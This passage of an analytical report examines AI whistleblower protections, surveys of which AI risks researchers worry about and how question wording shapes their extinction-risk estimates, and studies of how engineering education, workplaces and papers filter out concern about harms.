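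AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they respond and how many of the people who made reports have since left. The last figure would probably be the most useful. A small number of reports could mean that a lab has few problems or that nobody trusts the system, but if half of the people who made reports left within a year, their colleagues would have reason to worry.

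### Who reports, and what they fear

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases, and spent 1.5 to 3 hours researching each. The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his forties who worked for a large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and most of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, although at least a third also bore a grudge.

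The table shows how many of the 30 faced each deterrent before they reported. The evidence was often too thin to tell.

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost, such as losing colleagues' respect | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Worry about harming the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

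Of the 17 people whose expectations are known, 12 doubted that anyone would act, and better protection from dismissal would not change that. Very few worried about harming their organisation, but loyalty could still matter, because the sample includes only people who eventually reported and so leaves out employees who kept quiet out of loyalty.

The fear of retaliation was realistic. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and 20% to 30% lost their jobs unjustly. About half suffered career damage, while at least 17% benefited. These rates are probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous. Even without that bias, the margin of error on the retaliation figure would be about 18 percentage points, because there were only 30 cases.

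The results may not fully apply to AI. Researchers whom rival labs want to hire have less to fear from dismissal than an engineer at a nuclear plant does. But they also have more money to lose, and Beri and Baker note that AI is a tight-knit industry, where someone who loses their colleagues' respect could also lose most of their friends.

AIWI has collected newer cases from AI and technology companies. In most of its six cases with named whistleblowers, the person complained internally before going outside the company. Three of the six later founded organisations, one still works for the same company, and one won in court but cannot find work, according to AIWI. AIWI found that all six cases affected the company, but it counted greater public scrutiny as an effect, so almost any case reported in the news would count.

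Most AI whistleblowers may now be anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, most of which reached the public through the press. In one, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. In another, a leaked document showed that Meta's rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta then revised the rules. But AIWI's definition is loose, since the sources for its entry on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon included senior government officials who were not blowing the whistle on their employer.

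Anonymity is also becoming harder to keep. OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, then fed it news articles to work out which employees could have known the leaked information. A company has a legitimate interest in finding employees who pass secrets to competitors, but the same tool would also help it identify an employee who had told a reporter about a skipped safety test.

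### Dangers that break no law

Many frontier labs are based in California, and LawAI regards the state's labour code as the most important protection for their staff. The code prohibits employers from punishing anyone who reports a violation of any law, whether within the company or to the government. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, added protection for some disclosures about AI risks.

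| What the employee reports | Main protection in California |
|---|---|
| A violation of any law or regulation | State labour code |
| A lawful danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | SB 53 |
| A lawful danger below that threshold | None specific |

Suppose a safety tester finds that a new model would help an amateur build a bomb that could kill 30 people, and the company releases it anyway. The danger falls below SB 53's threshold, and the tester can't rely on the labour code if no law forbids the release. A court might still decide that dismissing the tester was against public policy, but that is hard to predict. Illinois protects any employee who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, a standard the tester could probably meet.

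Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A tester who described a lawful but dangerous model to an official might therefore risk a lawsuit.

Coxon's warning fell outside the labour code because it was public and alleged no crime. The code would probably not cover reports to METR either, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. Outside evaluators now do some of the work that regulators do in other industries, but an employee who confides in an evaluator doesn't get the same protection as one who goes to a regulator.

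Staff in Europe have somewhat broader rights. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure channel for reports about AI companies. American employees can sometimes present a safety problem as a financial one, for example if a company has misled investors about the risks. The US Justice Department also pays some whistleblowers a share of the money it recovers, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), but only for reports of misconduct for which the government can seize assets.

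Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees across the United States. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections, which would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded AIWI, think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In September, however, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress was very unlikely to act on AI before the November elections.

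The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. The argument has some merit, because if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one employee, and a public warning about a dangerous capability might teach others how to reproduce it. LawAI proposes a designated government office that can receive reports securely. This would protect the secrets, but employees would use the office only if they trusted the government to act on their reports.

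## Surveys of which AI risks researchers worry about

Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger fear that AI could kill everyone, but few AI researchers name that as their main worry. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked published AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Yet in another large survey, in October 2023, half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more. Most of the difference arises because one team asked for a single top worry and the other asked for a probability.

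### What researchers name first

O'Donovan's team, at University College London (UCL), analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to this question. The team sorted each answer by hand into up to three of 51 categories. The table lists the eight most common worries, then some rarer ones about companies or loss of control.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
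| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Technology companies | 2.1% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see in this a familiar view that the technology and its creators are neutral and the harm comes from users. That probably fits many of the answers, but not all. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, noted in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents said what kind of misuse they had in mind. In the team's example of an answer about malicious use, the respondent blames "bad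 actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations", so this quarter includes some distrust of institutions. Up to another 9% of answers were about concentrated power, the profit motive or technology companies.

Existential risk ranks 16th in the full list, but its rank depends on how broad the categories are. Adding the answers about alignment and control and about disempowerment would bring its total to as much as 8.4%, more than the share for jobs. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure understates how many people worried about controlling advanced AI. Merging malicious use with misuse would also produce a larger category. However the answers are grouped, a fairly small minority named losing control of AI as their main worry.

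### Differences between groups

Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% versus 4%). They were also more likely to say that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, although almost everyone agreed.

University and company researchers have similar main worries about AI, although they differ in how much they trust AI companies. Pew found a 21-point gap between university and company experts in their confidence in these companies, but in UCL's survey the two groups were equally likely to name existential risk. Company researchers were somewhat more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment, compared with 2% in universities. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI.

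People's worries were more closely related to whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, though the survey didn't define it. In the survey, 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% did not. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% against 1%) and much less likely to worry about hype (2% against 10%).

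People who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which seems at odds with fearing extinction. The group probably includes both enthusiasts and pessimists, since both have to believe that AGI is coming. Some people may also want their own country or employer to build it first because they think nobody can stop it. The survey can't show whether believing in AGI makes people worry about extinction or whether they get both views from the people around them.

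### Who should answer for the harm

Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. Respondents could believe this and still worry mainly about misuse, just as someone can blame a drug company for selling an easily abused painkiller. It is less clear whom they counted as creators, since a machine learning professor could agree while thinking of Google rather than themselves.

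A majority of respondents also thought the technology industry had too much influence over AI research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source. University researchers, who made up more than three-quarters of the sample, have an interest in both positions. They compete with companies for staff and computing power, and open models would give them something to study.

The team's earlier report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), found that AI researchers tended to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the idea that people object to a technology because they don't understand it. The researchers wanted the public to have a say in how AI is used but not in what gets built. They also wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science.

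Similar numbers of company and university researchers agreed that computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. This is hard to reconcile with the worries they named. The damage from misuse, misinformation and lost jobs depends on how criminals, voters and employers behave, and a computer science degree doesn't teach much about any of them. Technical expertise bears more directly on alignment, unreliable performance and the difficulty of understanding how a model works internally, and each was the main worry of about 4% of respondents.

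### Asking for a probability

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers for numerical estimates. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50, and got 2,778 responses. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question about extinction at random. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey, and its *FAQ* gives the wordings and medians.

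| What respondents put a probability on | Median |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |

Inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but similar groups should not have produced this pattern if they were estimating carefully. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. The difference could also be smaller than it looks, because people tend to pick round numbers such as 5 and 10.

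Estimates varied widely around the median. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. When asked about AI that could outperform humans at every task, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The survey also covered less drastic harms over the next 30 years. More than half of respondents thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. AI Impacts reports that at least a third thought the same about each of the eleven scenarios. Misinformation worried many people in both surveys, and the two samples may have held similar opinions.

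### One researcher, two answers

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that AI-generated misinformation will badly distort an election in the next five years, and a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. This researcher would give Grace's team 5% as the probability of extinction, but would name misinformation if O'Donovan's team asked what worries them most, because it is likely, could happen soon, and is something they have already seen.

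If all 100 people in a sample put the chance of human extinction at 5% but worried more about other risks, the median answer to Grace's question would be 5%, and nobody answering O'Donovan's would say they worried most about extinction. From the same sample, one newspaper could report that scientists see a one-in-20 chance of human extinction and another that no scientist is very worried about it.

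A critic might say that this researcher has the wrong priorities, because a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and no distorted election is likely to do comparable damage. The researcher may also be considering how soon each danger might arrive and whether they can do anything about it, as people usually do when choosing their main worry. Or they may not really believe the 5% and may have written it down only because they had to give a number. Asking the same people both questions, and then how they would divide a research budget between the two dangers, would help to show which explanation is right.

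### How much the format matters

Grace's team tested how wording affects answers more thoroughly than most survey researchers do, and found large effects. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every job. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs. On the question about tasks, people given a probability and asked for a year put the even chance 17 years away, while people given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

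Estimates of extinction risk may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of unlikely events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were lower by a factor of nearly a million, which would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

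AI Impacts doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant that the risk was negligible. Someone who thought so could type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those answers would have to be mistakes too. If 5% were a slip, the respondents who had thought most about the subject should have given lower figures than the rest, but theirs were similar or slightly higher. These arguments reasonably support the claim that researchers see a real risk. They give less support to the number itself, and Grace and colleagues say that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth.

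Question format doesn't always have such large effects. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI would have experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain. Here too, some people gave a probability for a fixed date and others gave a date for a fixed probability, but their forecasts did not differ significantly.

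Question format also affected the results of UCL's survey. When respondents could tick any number of harms on a list, they most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. In the written answers, only 4.0% gave privacy as their main worry and 1.1% gave training data. People who see a list are reminded of harms they would not have thought of, while those asked for "one thing" have to leave out their other worries. If existential risk were every respondent's second-biggest worry, the written answers would not have shown it.

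### The dispute over method

The two teams have criticised each other's surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's survey treats AI researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking them for probabilities reveals little about how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

Other researchers made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, who works on machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that Grace's team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of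 Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer them because he thought many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer".

Dietterich's refusal is a small example of how such a survey could exaggerate concern. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suggested that researchers who weren't worried might never have opened the survey. If researchers who gave extinction at least a 10% chance were three times as likely to respond as the others, a reported share of 40% would mean a true share of only 18%.

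AI Impacts replies that a bias this large is unlikely. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the questions on extinction. Half of the respondents were also asked about everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and so can't have been campaigners, had the same median estimate as the whole sample, 5%.

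The last point answers the charge of bias well, but it also weakens the case for treating the estimates as expert judgement. Only about one in ten respondents said the subject had been a particular interest. If people for whom it had "come up in conversation a few times" give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may reflect what educated people had heard about AI by 2023 more than anything respondents learned by building it. Dietterich similarly complained that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis.

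Grace gives two reasons for asking for guesses anyway. People had often claimed that nobody who works in AI takes extinction seriously, and the survey showed this was false. Governments also have to act on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone can forecast it well. The first argument depends only on respondents answering honestly, not on their guesses being accurate, so most of the criticism doesn't affect it.

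AI Impacts, in turn, criticises UCL's response rate, which it gives as 4% against its own 15%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. Counted the same way, UCL's rate is 7.6%, still about half that of AI Impacts.

AI Impacts also objects that UCL left out a fifth of the completed surveys. UCL's paper says it used only those from people who had ticked a consent box, which is a normal ethical requirement rather than a sign of selective reporting. A stronger criticism is that UCL reported no attempt to find out how people who ignored its emails differed from those who replied. Grace's team looked up many of its non-respondents and found that women had responded at about two-thirds of the average rate. Women also tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were too small a part of the field to change the results much.

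Grace's survey supports the claim that many AI researchers won't rule out catastrophe, and the UCL survey supports the claim that few of them think of it first. Neither supports a precise estimate of the danger, and the UCL team did not set out to provide one.

### Hopes, fears and familiarity

O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025), who grouped people by the overall pattern of their answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of scientists were positive, compared with 4% of the public, and 10% were sceptical, compared with 25% of the public. This fits Grace's finding that many optimists also think disaster is possible, so the field can't be neatly divided into worried and enthusiastic researchers.

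Researchers and the public differ mainly in how much good they expect from AI. In UCL's survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. More than a third of the public respondents saw no way AI could improve people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of the researchers. But both groups most often chose the same three harms from the list. Researchers may expect more good from AI because they know of benefits that other people haven't heard about, or because people who already expect great things of AI are more likely to enter the field.

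Dreksler and colleagues found a disagreement between AI researchers and the public that technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain. The two groups' forecasts of when AI would have experiences of its own did not differ significantly, but 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build such AI, compared with 17% of the researchers. The disagreement is therefore more likely to be about what people ought to do, or about how much risk is acceptable.

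In a smaller survey of 475 AAAI members about the direction of the field, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People who believe that have less reason to fear a loss of control soon. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. This is weak evidence of caution, because few people would oppose an acceptable balance.

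Some of the disagreement about extinction may come from how much researchers have read. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Reading the arguments might make people worry, but people who find the subject silly are also unlikely to read about it.

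### Who is in the sample

Survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. Three groups have answered very similar questions about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Who answered | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues, October 2023 | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | 25% |
| Audience at a public event at Harvard, before it began | Between 40% and 60% |

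The safety leaders were 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk who agreed to share their answers. They were asked only about the years before 2100, and their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so a single figure for both can mislead. Grace acknowledges that her own survey has the same weakness.

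These leaders have studied the problem more than most AI authors, which is a reason to take their higher figure seriously. But the figure may also be higher because many of them presumably chose the work already believing the risk was high. Grace's results slightly favour this second explanation, since respondents who had thought hard about the subject gave estimates only slightly higher than the others'. Among the summit's attendees, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power, while on average they leaned slightly towards less effort on AI systems taking over by themselves.

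The Harvard audience gave the highest estimates, though its members were not selected for expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their mean of 50.5% with 16.2% for the AI researchers who answered the original version of the question. It attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend. The organisers had also changed the question slightly and offered answer ranges, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

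### Whether the results still hold

Both large surveys are now somewhat out of date. UCL's fieldwork ended two years before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and researchers who wrote in 2024 that people misuse AI might now answer differently.

Researchers can come to expect powerful AI sooner without expecting worse results from it. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey, the date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Improvements in AI since 2023 are therefore not enough to show that researchers' estimates of extinction risk have risen.

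AI Impacts has released another round of its survey, conducted in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle summarizes the respondents' outlook as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures from staff at frontier AI companies, suggests that concern about losing control has spread in the labs, but its signatories are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

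*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) provides the newest evidence, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers might want a slowdown for different reasons, such as protecting jobs, stopping a few companies from gaining too much power, or preventing human extinction. The result therefore can't show whether the share who put existential risk first has grown much since 2024, when it was 3.4%.

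## Studies of training, workplaces and research papers

UCL's survey found that AI researchers worry most about how people use AI, but it couldn't show why those worries come to mind first. Professional culture may filter out some risks before anyone debates them. Social scientists have looked for such filtering in engineers' education, workplaces and published papers.

### How a culture can filter risks

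A hypothetical company sells landlords an AI tool for ranking tenants. The tool gives lower rankings to people who have moved often, including some who moved to escape a violent partner.

The engineers learned at university to predict missed payments from past records, and their teachers left the question of who ought to get housing to other departments, so the harm doesn't look like an engineering problem to them. It is also hard to measure, because the records include how often people moved but not why. When a tenant who would have paid the rent is refused, the refusal isn't counted as an error because the tenant never gets the chance to pay.

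Rewards have the same effect. Raising the tool's accuracy from 81% to 84% might earn an engineer a promotion or a conference paper, but spending a month interviewing refused tenants probably won't. Engineers who notice the harm anyway may leave it to the landlord, who makes the final decision, while the landlord assumes the engineers have already dealt with it.

If half of the people who might have raised the problem drop out at each of these four stages (training, measurement, rewards and responsibility), only about 60 out of 1,000 are left. The others could all drop out without being callous. This account combines findings from separate studies, none of which followed a single harm through all four stages.

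### What happens to engineering students

Erin Cech, a sociologist with an engineering degree, tested whether students care less about public welfare as they train. Her article *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014) follows more than 300 students at four American colleges: a large state school, an elite technology school, a liberal arts college and an engineering-only college, according to NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014). They answered a survey once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduating, according to EdTech Magazine's *How technology creates culture disengagement* (2013).

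Cech measured how much students cared about their professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness, which included helping others in need. She found that students left college less concerned about public welfare than when they arrived, and that the concern did not return among those who took engineering jobs.

Cech blames three beliefs that are common in engineering. The first is that engineering should be free of politics, which makes social questions seem off-topic. The second is that technical and social matters are separate and the technical ones are worth more. The third is that people mostly get what their talent and effort deserve, which makes inequality seem fair rather than something engineers should fix.

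The survey supports this explanation only indirectly. Students thought their courses gave less weight to ethics, policy and writing than to mathematics and science, and Cech found that the emphasis they perceived was related to their own beliefs. But students who don't care about ethics may pay less attention when a lecturer discusses it.

Cech followed the same people over time, so her study is better evidence of socialisation than most research on technology workers. It shows less clearly that engineering courses caused the change, since students of history or biology may also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. The students were also not AI researchers, and they must have started their degrees by about 2006, because Cech presented an early version of the study, *Trained to Disengage?*, in June 2010.

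Goldenkoff and Cech's *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* describes a later survey of over 500 working engineers, which suggests that teaching can help. Those who had received training in ethics and public welfare were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have acted on one. These are relative figures, so if 20 in 100 untrained engineers had noticed an issue, 26 in 100 trained ones would have. Engineers who already cared about ethics may have been more likely to choose the training or to remember it, which probably explains some of the difference.

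In *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, Cech told IEEE Spectrum that a single ethics course, "bracketed off" from the technical material, may be part of the problem. Students could come away thinking that ethics is a separate subject they have finished.

### Engineers who notice a problem

Many engineers do notice ethical problems. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed software engineers in 2022 about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

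One engineer's experience shows how little the outcome of raising a concern can depend on skill or conscience. He reported an error that affected the safety of construction cranes. There had been several prominent crane accidents, and his employer immediately investigated and fixed the error. In another job, a client wanted software that would round down the GPS coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer, who had been through a flood himself, suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary so that somebody could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

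The engineer understood both problems and proposed a sensible solution to the second, but only the crane error threatened something his employer wanted to protect. Other engineers learned to use such incentives. One machine-learning researcher feared that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. The researcher persuaded managers to build a less worrying one by pointing out that the team was short of staff.

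Engineers' private circumstances mattered too. One felt able to act because he had inherited life insurance money. Another explained that Indian colleagues on American work visas might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Some found it harder to object when their boss was friendly. Widder and colleagues conclude that ethics training should do more than help engineers spot problems, because many lack the power to fix them.

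This doesn't contradict Cech's finding. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how many engineers never notice a problem. They also heard only the engineers' side. The client might have had a reason for the rounding that the engineer didn't know about or didn't find convincing.

Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a big technology company at the time. A sought-after researcher at a frontier lab has far more bargaining power than a contractor, though a visa can tie either to an employer.

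### Leaving it to the next person

Programmers usually build large systems from self-contained parts, so that each person can work on one part without understanding the others. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects, and found that this way of working also affects who feels responsible for harm. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was somebody else's job.

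One of them had built a machine translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had made it. His audience cared about speed and accuracy, so he didn't expect anyone to check the translations for bias. He assumed the next engineer would know about bias, and said "the final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the system.

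Each of these assumptions is reasonable by itself. But a client may buy a translation system because it has no translation experts of its own, and it would then struggle to find the bias. The client also can't easily change a component that somebody else built three steps earlier.

People whose work was further from any particular use felt even less responsible. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer uses to make gun barrels. If many AI researchers see their work this way, that would help explain why so many name misuse as their main worry.

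People can sometimes see harm even when they are separated from users. A client asked another interviewee's team for what it called "object tracking". The interviewee, who may have been the only person on the team to watch the client's videos, saw garment workers working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as time spent doing nothing. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up.

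An earlier industry study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found the same tendency to pass responsibility on. Its respondents wanted to prevent harm, but however responsible they felt, they ultimately left the main responsibility to users. One developer of healthcare AI took the matter more personally than the others and felt directly responsible for some users' wellbeing. The prospect of physical harm may therefore strengthen a developer's sense of duty without changing who is expected to answer for the harm.

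More recent work suggests that attitudes are only part of the problem. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which companies keep such poor records that failures are hard to trace to their source. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that accountability also gets diluted among the teams and levels of management within a single organisation. Even a conscientious engineer may therefore be unable to find out what happened to their work.

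Frontier labs train their own models and sell them directly, so their staff should find it easier to see where the models end up. But a contract can again leave staff with no say in the consequences. Andreas Kirsch complained that Google would not decide what human supervision was "appropriate" when the Pentagon used its AI. That leaves the decision to the customer, much as the translation engineer did.

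Twenty-seven interviews can show that some engineers hold a view, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. If one engineer in ten holds the view, a random sample of 27 has a 94% chance of including at least one who does. If half the sample held it, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. Widder and Nafus's sample also wasn't random, since they relied partly on people they already knew and on referrals.

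### Staff whose job is ethics

A company can settle whose job it is to look for harm by hiring people to do it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The staff said their coworkers were usually friendly and willing to help, but that they themselves rarely had the authority to make anyone change a product.

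Launch dates were one obstacle, because teams often consulted the ethics staff when a model was already finished and any serious objection would delay its release. Companies also reorganised constantly, which could break the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done. One intern, called James in the study, had three bosses in three months.

Measurement also caused problems. James's employer wanted users to spend more time on its platform. To justify slowing the spread of harmful material, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw anyone manage it. When ethics staff asked engineers to test whether a model treated different groups fairly, some engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, but no law or agreed standard set a threshold.

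Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, warns that relying on numbers gives authority to harms that people can count and pushes aside what affected people say. Yet some ethics staff wanted more numbers. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had heard that everything would change if a chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. Both views are plausible, because a target would make managers pay attention, but only to what it measured.

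Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. He left when he realised that if a problem appeared just before or after a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower", with nothing to protect him. Because finding problems was his job alone, he also bore most of the risk of reporting them. Interviewees thought that people from marginalised groups were especially exposed to this risk, because their experience of discrimination made them feel they had to speak up. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 while trying to publish a paper on the risks of large language models.

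Other employees may not know that their company has ethics staff. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers at big technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, but product managers are the people such a team needs to reach.

The study probably misses some of the worst cases, and perhaps some of the best, because many of the more than 150 people the team approached declined on account of secrecy agreements or legal advice. A few interviewees described a better system, in which every product needed an early impact assessment and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. The obstacles therefore depend at least partly on how a company organises its work.

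### What researchers put in their papers

Authors write papers to win over reviewers, so papers show what authors think their field rewards. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main non-technical parts of each paper line by line and noted every quality it presented as desirable.

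| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Valued building on past work | 88% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Valued novelty | 77% |
| Gave at least some justification for how it served a need in society | 15% |
| Mentioned any possible negative effect | 2% |

None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Some that ignored possible harms were about identifying people in images or swapping faces in videos, where the potential for abuse is well known.

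Birhane and colleagues also argue that the values most common in the field's papers concentrate power. For example, most papers that praised efficiency treated it as a way to build bigger systems rather than to manage with less, which favours companies that can afford to expand. This argument is more open to dispute than the counts, because a method that halves the cost of training also helps a small university laboratory. The share of papers with authors from companies did rise from 24% to 55% over the decade, but that doesn't show that the values caused the rise.

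The counts of papers that mention harms are more reliable than the counts of values, because two team members reading the same paper agreed well on whether it discussed negative effects but only moderately on which values it expressed.

Some of the 98% of authors who didn't mention harm may still have seen danger in their work. Conference papers are short, and an author who expects reviewers to ignore a paragraph about surveillance may cut it to make room for another experiment. The team also didn't compare AI papers with papers from other sciences. If highly cited chemistry papers rarely discuss harm either, the omission may have more to do with scientific papers in general than with AI.

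In 2020, NeurIPS started to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examined a sample of these statements and found discussion of bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Researchers' earlier silence was therefore at least partly because the conference hadn't asked. But a required statement doesn't show what its author believes, since an author can write one quickly to satisfy the rules. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021.

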